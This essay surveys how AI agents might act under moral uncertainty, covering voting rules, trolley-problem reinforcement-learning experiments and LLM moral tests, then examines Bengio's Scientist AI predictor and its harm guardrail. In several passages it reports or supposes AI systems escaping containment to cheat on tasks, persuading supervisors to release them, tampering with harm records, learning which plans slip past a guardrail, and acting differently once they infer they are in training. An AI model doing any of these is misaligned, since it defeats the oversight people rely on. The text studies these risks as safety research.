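Catholic theologians argued for centuries about what to do when respected authorities disagree over whether an act is sinful. In 1577 Bartolomé de Medina defended probabilism, which allows a person to follow a well-supported opinion even if the opposite is more probable. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *The Alignment Problem*, Brian Christian ends his chapter on uncertainty by comparing these debates with the problem of guiding a machine when ethical theories conflict.

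In 2020 MacAskill and colleagues knew of only one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt at length with how to choose when unsure which moral theory is right. Bogosian applied the question to AI in 2017, arguing that moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate, and that any single theory is unlikely to be right when so many compete. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) repeats both arguments. MacAskill discussed the subject for an AI safety audience in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018).

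### From credences to a choice

Suppose an agent has 60% credence in theory A, under which an act scores +1, and 40% credence in theory B, under which the same act scores −10. Doing nothing scores 0 under both theories.

The simplest rule is to follow the most probable theory, so the agent acts. MacAskill and colleagues object that this ignores how much is at stake. In one of their examples, a doctor has a drug that both a human patient and a chimpanzee need, and she thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare matters greatly and that it doesn't matter at all. Giving the whole dose to either patient could be gravely wrong. Splitting it is only slightly wrong on both views, so it seems the sensible choice, although neither theory ranks it first.

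The rule also depends on how one counts theories. Someone might have a credence of 2% in utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing, and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off. Under the rule, this person must follow utilitarianism even when the act it requires is wrong according to all 98 versions of prioritarianism.

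MacAskill and colleagues prefer to maximise expected choiceworthiness when the theories' scores are comparable. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option. The agent weights each theory's score by its credence:

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4

This is below 0, so the agent does nothing. But if someone divides all of theory B's scores by ten, the result becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, and the agent acts. This doesn't change theory B, because its rankings and the relative sizes of its differences stay the same. The agent's choice therefore depends on how the two theories' scores are scaled relative to each other, which neither theory specifies.

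MacAskill and colleagues use the example of a drug that gives a person nine more years of life to show that a case on which two theories agree can fail to set the exchange rate between their units. A utilitarian counts 9 units of benefit at any age. A prioritarian who takes the square root of a person's total years counts √25 − √16 = 1 unit for a 16-year-old and √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 units for a 64-year-old. One prioritarian unit is therefore worth 9 utilitarian units for the 16-year-old and about 17 for the 64-year-old, and neither theory determines which rate is correct.

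### Giving each theory an equal say

If no exchange rate is correct, the agent can at least stop a theory from gaining influence merely because its numbers are large. Ted Lockhart proposed rescaling every theory so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for each. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favours theories that put nearly everything at one extreme or the other. They imagine Sophie, who has a 1% credence that lying is absolutely wrong and a 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion people living in agony. With equal ranges, lying to a murderer at her door is as bad under the first theory as that outcome is under the second, so she may not lie even to save her family.

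They recommend equalising the variance of the theories' scores instead. For each theory, the agent subtracts the average score from each option's score and divides the result by the standard deviation. A theory that puts most options at the extremes has a large standard deviation relative to its range, so the division shrinks its scale more. For theories that only rank options, they recommend the Borda rule. Under each theory, an option gains one point for each option ranked below it and loses one for each ranked above it. The agent then weights these scores by its credence in each theory and adds them up.

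Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain. Dale and Saad also favour a parliamentary approach for AI.

| Rule | Original scores | Theory B's scores divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable theory | Act | Act |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Do nothing | Act |
| Equal range or variance, for this choice alone | Act | Act |
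| Parliament voting by majority | Act, unless B's delegates strike a bargain | The same |

With only two options, equalising the variance within a single choice turns every theory's scores into +1 and −1, so the agent always follows the more probable theory. The rule reflects high stakes only if one measures the variance over many choices. A parliament can also reflect them, because theory B's delegates can concede minor matters in exchange for votes on this one.

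### Trolley problems on a grid

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) built grid versions of the problem and trained agents in them. The trolley moves one cell at a time towards a group of 1 to 10 people. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches the fork, the trolley hits one bystander instead.

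Flipping the switch harms one person, so utilitarianism and deontology both score it −1. Doing nothing scores −X under utilitarianism, which here counts everyone harmed, and 0 under deontology, which judges acts by rules and here counts only harm the agent causes.

Ecoffet and Lehman compared three ways of combining the theories:

- *Expected choiceworthiness.* The agent maximises a single reward, the sum of the two scores weighted by credence.
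- *Nash voting.* Each theory has its own neural network and the same budget of votes, which it spends for or against actions. The system multiplies the votes by the theory's credence. The networks train against each other, ideally until neither can gain by changing its votes alone.
- *Variance voting.* The system estimates the total future score of each action under each theory, then divides by the theory's typical spread over the situations the agent meets. The votes therefore have to reflect the theory's real preferences.

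They mapped each agent's behaviour for 300 levels of credence and 300 values of X. The table gives the approximate credence in utilitarianism above which the agent flips the switch. These thresholds are calculated from the paper's scores for a simplified game with one decision.

| People on the main track | Expected choiceworthiness | The same, with deontology's scores multiplied by ten | Nash voting | Variance voting | Variance voting with a "doomsday" option |
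|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 91% | 50% | 84% | 97% |
| 5 | 20% | 71% | 50% | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 10% | 53% | 50% | 37% | 78% |

Multiplying deontology's scores by ten doesn't change its preferences, but it changes the behaviour of the agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness. It has no effect on variance voting.

Nash voting is insensitive to the stakes when there is only one decision to make. Each network uses its whole voting budget on that decision, so the theory with the higher credence wins whether two lives are at risk or ten. When Ecoffet and Lehman put two trolley problems in each episode and hid the stakes of the later one, the networks learned to save votes when little was at stake, and the agent became somewhat sensitive to the number of lives at risk.

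### Compromise and the doomsday button

In another version, the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, and the switch now sends the trolley towards two people.

| Theory | Push the man | Flip the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

The switch is a natural compromise, but Nash voting almost never chose it. Instead, it chose the option favoured by the theory with slightly more credence, either pushing the man or doing nothing. Variance voting chose the switch when the credences were fairly close. In the simplified calculation with six people on the track, it does so whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between about 25% and 80%. Nash voting also sometimes compromised if its networks were trained without information about which theory they were facing, which suggests that tactical voting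 was part of the problem.

Variance voting has a different fault. Ecoffet and Lehman added a button that harms a huge number of people, with a score of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Pressing it is never the best choice under either theory, and the agent never does. But the button increases utilitarianism's spread far more than deontology's, which weakens the utilitarian vote on everything else. An agent that would have saved ten people at a credence of 40% now lets them die (see the last column of the earlier table). The designers could remove the button, but this would not work if pressing it were the best choice under a third theory with a tiny credence.

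No voting rule avoids every such problem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, a rule that does not use chance can't both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options, unless one voter is a dictator. Variance voting respects unanimous preferences. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting ignores irrelevant options but may fail to respect unanimous preferences, though they have no proof.

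Choosing a theory by lottery at each step would escape Arrow's theorem but create a worse danger. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% favours shutting down the internet permanently, the lottery has a 63% chance of picking that theory at least once in 1,000 draws.

Another problem arises only when an agent acts over several steps. In one grid, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man. Under deontology, the lie is a minor wrong and the push is a serious one. Standard Q-learning computes each theory's score for an action as if that theory alone will determine every later action. The utilitarian score for lying therefore includes the lives that the push would save, and the agent lies. Deontology then outvotes utilitarianism on the push, so the agent has lied without saving anyone. Ecoffet and Lehman solved this by scoring each action according to what the agent will do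 next under all its theories combined.

These experiments illustrate the approach more than they show how realistic agents would behave. The researchers chose the scores themselves, ran each version once and found that Nash voting often failed to settle on stable behaviour. Much of the outcome follows from arithmetic, but the lie to the guard is a useful discovery because philosophers had mostly discussed single choices between complete outcomes. The agents take the credences as an input, so a designer can change those credences later without retraining the agents.

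*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) continues the work on plans with several steps, with the example of someone who could steal insulin or wait. The planner gives strict priority to the theory that the people affected trust more. If they trust the theories equally, it compares arguments for and against each plan. *Accounting for Context* (2026) lets credences depend on the situation. It finds that many ways of combining theories then violate even a weak version of the unanimity condition, so an agent may choose an option that every theory ranks below the same alternative.

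### Language models facing dilemmas

Language models acquire moral views in training without anyone setting credences. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several models at first declined to endorse an action in dilemmas such as the trolley problem, and chose only when pressed. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a small model reported a confidence of 8 or 9 when it firmly recommended diverting the trolley. It also reported a confidence of 8 when it answered that there was no one right choice, so its stated confidence is a poor guide to its moral uncertainty.

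Many tests measure whether a model shares people's preferences, not whether those preferences are right. For example, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models up to 10,000 dilemmas about driverless cars and measures how far their choices are from the average human's.

Some researchers have tried to build in explicit moral theories. *MoralReason* (2025) uses 680 ambiguous scenarios to train models to apply utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics to new cases. The models learn to apply a given framework, so a designer would still need a rule for combining frameworks, and the choice of rule can affect who gets hurt, as the trolley agents show. *MET* (2026) lets the language model choose this rule from a list that includes following the most probable theory, maximising expected value and avoiding the most harmful outcome.

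Pooling the moral judgements of several models does not necessarily help. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combines such judgements into a collective opinion. Most models were close to undecided on deontology and utilitarianism and agreed little with each other. When the researchers adjusted one model to match the collective opinion, its agreement with that opinion fell. The paper presents this as a strength, since the method does not invent a consensus where none exists.

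### Values that may have no common scale

All these methods assume that each theory scores or at least ranks the options. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) questions this assumption, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, there is no correct rate for trading one value against another, and no utility function (a single numerical score for every outcome) can fully represent what people value.

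This is a serious problem for Bayesian value learning. An assistant that infers a person's reward function assumes that one exists and is uncertain only about which one is right. If Berlin is correct, every hypothesis in the assistant's prior is false. More evidence may then make it more confident in a false hypothesis, as it did for the coin program that considered only two answers, both wrong.

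Spizzirri argues that keeping several separate scores instead, and ruling out only options that are worse on every score, postpones the difficulty until the system has to act. An automated content moderator has to remove a post or leave it up, even when free expression and users' safety conflict. It must then use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. Variance voting illustrates this, because once the agent has settled on its behaviour, the method amounts to a weighted sum of the theories' scores.

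But people also have to act when their values conflict, so the need to choose isn't by itself an argument against machines. MacAskill and colleagues offer variance voting as a fair procedure for cases where no true exchange rate exists, so its weights don't have to represent how much each value is worth. Spizzirri could reply that fairness between theories is another contested value. He argues similarly against using people's preferences about how to resolve conflicts, because those preferences conflict too.

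Another reply is that values may be comparable in some cases even if they have no common scale. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Rebecca, who can't decide whether a good life consists of pleasure or of self-realisation. One option gives her only pleasure, another only self-realisation, and a third almost the maximum of both. Most people would take the third without knowing how much pleasure is worth a given amount of self-realisation. This reply does not help when every option sacrifices a lot of something important.

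A Bayesian can also enlarge the prior to include moral theories that leave some pairs of options unranked. An agent with some credence in such a theory could leave those choices to a person, as robots with incomplete preferences can in the off-switch game. Spizzirri objects that asking about every hard case would take too much human time, and that a person's choice doesn't show what is right. The objection about time is weaker if hard cases are rare.

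Spizzirri's other main argument is that an AI system changes the world its values were written for. Suppose designers tell an assistant to get consent, meaning explicit approval, before important actions. Over time, users come to trust the assistant so much that they approve things they would once have refused. The designers never considered whether this still counts as consent, so their prior contains no hypotheses about it.

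Spizzirri thinks regular retraining would help with this problem, but he argues that the system would still pursue a fixed target between updates, and that new data would not change the concepts it uses to interpret them. He wants values to develop through continuing interaction with people, but admits that nobody knows whether this is achievable. He also accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor.

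*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) proposes something between the two positions. Its AI system would work under a constitution that guarantees minimum welfare and protects the institutions people need to keep developing their moral views. Within those limits, the system would spread its credence over many value systems. As moral data arrived, it would adopt whichever distribution fit the data with the smallest KL divergence from the old distribution. For ordinary evidence, this gives the same answer as Bayes' rule. Someone would still have to decide what counts as moral data, and people who hold different moral theories are likely to disagree about that too.

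## Scientist AI: a predictor meant to have no goals

The robots and assistants in the earlier sections all have a goal, even when they are unsure what it is. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build a powerful AI system with no goals. His proposed Scientist AI would estimate how likely statements are to be true, including statements about the harm an action might do. People, or separate programs that people can inspect, would make the decisions.

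### LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. The nonprofit grew out of Mila, the Québec AI institute he had founded. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two main uses for the system: blocking harmful actions by other AI systems, and helping researchers in fields such as medicine generate hypotheses.

LawZero began with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million by the time it won a grant from the Gates Foundation in August 2025, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing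 capacity in Canada.

That month, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. Bengio and his colleagues blame how developers train such systems. A language model that learns to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and RLHF then rewards it for how its answers affect the people who rate them.

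### Following the most pessimistic plausible theory

The project's mathematics began with work on a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's proposed actions and rejects the dangerous ones. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how such a program could limit the risk of harm when the true theory of the world is unknown.

They compare the problem to a committee whose members each hold a different theory, all compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the others may outweigh the one who is right. If it adopts the highest estimate, it can never underestimate the harm. But someone can always invent a theory under which any action is a disaster, so the committee should consider only plausible theories.

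Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable, using their posterior probabilities. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The table gives an invented example.

| Theory | Posterior | Share of the total so far | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 1% |
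| C | 9% | 9% | 20% |
| D | 1% | 1% | 90% |

With α = 5%, the guardrail keeps theories A, B and C and puts the chance of harm at no more than 20%. The average over all four theories is 3.1%, so a guardrail that used the average and rejected anything above 5% would allow the action.

The 20% limit is not certain to hold, because bad luck in the data may have made the true theory look implausible. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory stays on the list, at every moment, with a probability of at least

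1 − α / (prior probability of the true theory)

The proof uses the fact that if a theory is true, the average value of 1 divided by its posterior never rises as data arrive. The chance that a true theory's posterior ever falls below a tenth of its prior is therefore at most one in ten. If each of the four theories has a prior of 25%, the guarantee holds with at least 80% probability. To raise that to 99%, the designers would have to lower α to 0.25%. The guardrail would then also keep D, and its limit on the chance of harm would rise to a nearly useless 90%.

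This trade-off gets worse with more theories. If a million theories start out equally likely, α must be below one in a million to give any guarantee. The true theory must also be on the list from the start. Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for data that are independent samples from one fixed source. With enough data, the guardrail can multiply each theory's posterior by its predicted harm, pick the theory with the highest product and use that theory's estimate. In the example, that theory is again C. However, nobody can say in advance how much data is enough, and an agent's experiences are not independent samples, because they depend on its earlier actions.

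### Exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulated game with ten slot machines. Each machine has some of ten possible features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. There are 1,024 possible lists, few enough for the agent to compute its posterior exactly. A payout above a certain limit makes the machine explode, which ends the game, so the machines that pay most are also the most dangerous. A game lasts up to 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

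With a low α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. The bound is mathematically sound, but in this game a guardrail using it with a middling α did about as well as one using the ordinary Bayesian average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

The game also shows how small risks add up. One guardrail had access to the hidden list and rejected only pulls with more than a 10% chance of an explosion, but many agents still died. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying.

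Another difficulty is that a guardrail learns about harm from records, which an agent might tamper with. As long as the records are accurate, the theory that predicts harm and the theory that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. If α is small enough, both are likely to stay on the list until the first tampering attempt. The guardrail can then reject that attempt if the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

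### From a guardrail to a whole system

In February 2025, Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed building an entire AI system on these lines, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They suggested that it could also help researchers build smarter AI systems safely, a task they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents. To keep Scientist AI from becoming an agent, they would train it towards an objective that does not depend on its interactions with the world. According to a non-technical overview on LawZero's website, agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act, and the plan is to increase the system's intelligence while limiting its goals and its means to act.

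Researchers had long discussed "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that an isolated oracle can still affect the world through its answers, and might persuade its supervisors to let it out. It suggests, among other remedies, letting the oracle choose only from a short list of answers that people already believe to be safe. That remedy is designed for the worst case, in which the oracle is trying to escape, whereas Bengio hopes to train an oracle that has no preference about whether it escapes.

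*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., July 2026) gives the full argument for this and was written by ten LawZero researchers and six others. It divides the system into three stages. The first rewrites the training data, the second makes predictions, and the third determines what to release.

### Keeping "someone said X" apart from X

An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like those in its training data, whereas Scientist AI would treat each sentence as an event to explain. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society's website, which says that the Earth is "constantly accelerating upward" at 9.8 metres per second squared and that this is why things fall. The rewriting stage would turn this into a record that the society's website made the claim in 2025, which is true whether or not the claim itself is.

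The system treats the claim as a separate statement and has to infer whether it is true. Suppose the society would publish the sentence with 90% probability whether or not it was true. The two likelihoods are then equal, so the record doesn't change the probability of the claim. Measurements of gravity reduce that probability to nearly zero, because falling objects accelerate at about 9.78 metres per second squared at the equator and 9.83 at the poles, whereas a flat Earth accelerating upward as one piece would give the same figure everywhere.

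Only measurements, completed computations, proofs and the like go into the data as plain facts. Everything else is recorded as who said what, and when, so "Hello!" becomes the true statement that a certain person said hello. This should also give some protection against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to an AI system in a document, because the system would record those instructions as something the document contained.

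Scientist AI also treats moral claims as records of what people said. Bengio and colleagues offer no guarantee that the system will find out whether torture is wrong, even if there is a true answer.

Bengio and colleagues list what the rewriting must achieve but give no algorithm for it, and many cases are hard to classify. A table in a medical journal might be a measurement or only a claim that someone measured something, and some published tables are fraudulent. They would treat doubtful cases as claims. This is cautious, but in fields such as history it leaves very few plain facts to learn from, so the network might learn that "X is true" means little more than "people say X".

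Their answer is that one fact can explain many statements. If a drug causes headaches, that fact accounts for statements by patients, by doctors and in leaflets, in several languages. A network that represents the fact can therefore compress the data better than one that learns every statement separately. They call this an assumption and propose ways to test it, such as checking whether the system's answers stay the same when someone rephrases or translates the question.

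### Probabilities and explanations

In the second stage, a neural network called the Predictor takes a question and its context and returns a probability. Its training objective has to be lowest when every answer matches the Bayesian posterior. The prior covers causal models of the world, written as programs, and favours short ones. Because programs can express any known scientific theory, Bengio and colleagues expect the truth to be among the hypotheses. The exact posterior is even less feasible to compute here than for image classifiers, and they leave the choice of approximation open. The Predictor also has to be trained from scratch, without an existing language model's weights, because it may learn only from rewritten data.

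They call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the limits of the computation, not on the effects those answers will have. An answer that is honest in this sense can still be wrong.

A second model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might help to answer a question, and the Predictor judges how likely they are. Suppose the question is whether a bridge will close tomorrow, and a newspaper says that the bridge has a crack. The Explainer must propose "the bridge has a crack" as one of the hidden causes, because the rules require it to include the truth of any claim in the question. If the Predictor gives the crack a probability of 80%, a closure 90% if there is a crack and 5% if there isn't, the answer is

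0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 73%

In practice, the system would sample several sets of such causes and average the results. A user could inspect the causes and see, for example, that the answer depends heavily on trusting the newspaper. Training with these hidden statements also makes the Predictor estimate whether claims are true, instead of only predicting what people will say.

### Deciding whether to release an answer

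The third stage is ordinary code, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold. Before releasing an answer, it asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if the answer goes out and how likely the harm is if the system says nothing. It then compares the log-odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p is the probability of harm with the answer and p₀ is the probability without it. If p is 0.1% and p₀ is 0.01%, the log-odds are −6.9 and −9.2, a gap of about 2.3. That exceeds a threshold of 1, so the guardrail withholds the answer.

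Log-odds make the rule very sensitive to rare harms and much less sensitive to common ones. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 50% to 55% has a gap of only 0.2 and would pass, although it adds more than 50 times as much risk as the answer the guardrail withheld. The rule as written has no separate limit on p itself, but designers could add one.

Small gaps can also accumulate. If 100 answers each add 0.1 to the log-odds of the same harm, every answer passes, but together they raise its probability from 0.01% to about 69%. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a second limit on the total increase over the whole period of use, but they have not yet worked out how to divide that total among the individual answers. The rule also relies on silence being safe, which it isn't if, for example, a doctor urgently needs to know whether two drugs interact.

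Some forecasts change the thing they predict. Suppose that if the system forecasts a 5% chance that a bank will fail, depositors stay calm and the chance is 5%, but if it forecasts 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90%. Either forecast would be accurate once published. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between them to the scaffold, which might pick the less harmful one under a rule that people have written down and checked, so that the Predictor never has to prefer one future to another.

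The 2024 guardrail used the highest estimate of harm from any plausible theory. The 2026 version uses the Predictor's single probability, which is an average over theories, so the caution has to come from the threshold. In the earlier example, the 2024 guardrail would use 20% and the 2026 version would use 3.1%.

### Why training should not produce hidden goals

The case for safety has two parts. One is that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. The developers train on a fixed dataset and may not choose a version of the network because its answers led to better results. They can add those results to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations. The Predictor still learns to forecast the consequences of its own answers, because the guardrail depends on such forecasts.

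Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves left or right along a line at random. Publishing a forecast that it will move right makes it more likely to do so. To steer the marker to +5, a predictor would have to favour "right" whenever the marker was below 5, including at 0. But left and right are mirror images in this world, so a predictor that is indifferent to consequences must give mirror-image forecasts on the two sides and exactly 50% at 0, and therefore cannot steer the marker to +5. It could still steer the marker to 0, because pushing inwards from both sides is symmetrical, so the protection only covers outcomes that have a distinct mirror image.

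The other part is that a predictor could cause a great disaster only by making many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users by sending each of them 100 critical messages. The guardrail would have to mistakenly judge all 10,000 messages safe. If 1% of the possible predictors with a given overall accuracy made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000.

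Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this number depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. A network that wrongly treats flattery as harmless could approve all 10,000 messages because of that one mistake, just as one cyst can cause two false positives. They reply that such a mistake would conflict with the network's other answers, such as those about psychologists' findings, and that training penalises contradictions. They also require training to include a minimum share of questions about harm. But they accept that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors barely affect the training loss.

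### What the theorem proves

The designers first choose a harm, such as the system copying itself to an outside server, and a limit on how much the system may add to its log-odds. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would exceed this limit. The theorem then says that, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

R and C both refer to groups of possible predictors with the same training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the weights are still random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a group. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

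The proof is short. Within each group, the dangerous share starts at R or less and grows by a factor of at most C, so the average share over all groups is at most C times R. It is harder to show that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this, but nobody can calculate either number for a real network. Random weights almost never give accurate predictions, so researchers cannot estimate R for accurate predictors just by drawing random networks and counting. They could disprove a claimed value by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

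Consequence invariance is a reason to expect a small C, because the training signal does not reward predictors for being dangerous. It does not prove that C is small, because training might still favour dangerous predictors by accident. For example, a shortcut that improved ordinary predictions might also hide a certain kind of harm.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler result that does not use C or R. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the system is safe if a guardrail based on the exact posterior would be safe. The result does not cover the imperfect predictors that finite training produces, which are the only ones anyone will be able to use.

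Both results measure danger by the posterior instead of by what would actually happen. If the data contain no sign that a new chemical is toxic, even a perfect Predictor may predict that it is safe, and the resulting deaths would not count as a failure under the theorem. The argument also does not cover isolated honest mistakes, deliberate misuse by people, or data that someone selected to cause harm.

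### Could the posterior itself be dangerous?

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how even an ideal posterior might go wrong. Some short programs simulate whole worlds, and intelligent beings in such a world might deliberately predict our observations correctly until a prediction came up that they wanted to distort. A prior that favours short programs could give a lot of weight to the program that simulates them.

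Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain a theory about a scheming agent without itself being a scheming agent. If the evidence supports that theory, the predicted harm goes up and the guardrail withholds more answers. This works for a theory that predicts harm, but the beings Christiano imagined would predict safety at the crucial moment. The 2024 rule used the highest harm estimate from any theory on the list, so these beings could not have lowered the result while the true theory was still there, but they could lower an average even with the true theory included.

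A network might also contain knowledge that does not appear in its answers. The problem of extracting it is known as eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues expect the Explainer to help, because its reasons must be in words and training penalises reasons that do not support the conclusion. They concede that this is only a partial solution, since some of what a network has learned may be impossible to put into words.

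### Agents around the predictor

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems which only answer questions will lose out to agents, because agents can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run, and so learn faster. Bengio and colleagues answer that the scaffold can search databases or run experiments for the Predictor, as long as the purpose is to answer the current question more accurately and the results never reward the Predictor for changing the world. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of such a system to later work, and it is unknown whether it could keep up with agents trained by trial and error.

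LawZero also wants to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks other companies' agents. Even if the guardrail rarely approves a harmful plan by mistake, an agent that proposes enough harmful plans will probably get one through. An agent that learns which plans pass will get more through, much as language models learn to exploit the errors of a reward model. The 2024 paper listed this as an open problem, and the 2026 theorem does not address it because the theorem concerns only goals that arise inside the Predictor.

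LawZero says its approach involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This is plausible for the Predictor, since honest answers serve both. But the guardrail still has to trade safety against usefulness, as it did with the slot machines.

No published experiment has tested the complete design. Bengio and colleagues suggest training an existing language model further on rewritten data, to see whether it reasons more accurately and behaves more safely than an ordinary one. The experiment on LawZero's research page instead tested whether language models can detect changes to their own internal activity. LawZero's researchers switched off some of this activity in models with 8 to 32 billion weights, as dropout does, or added random noise to it. The models could usually tell which sentence had been affected, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use dropout in training, so an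 ordinary model might detect it, infer that it is being trained, and behave differently. The experiment provides no evidence that Scientist AI would avoid this problem.
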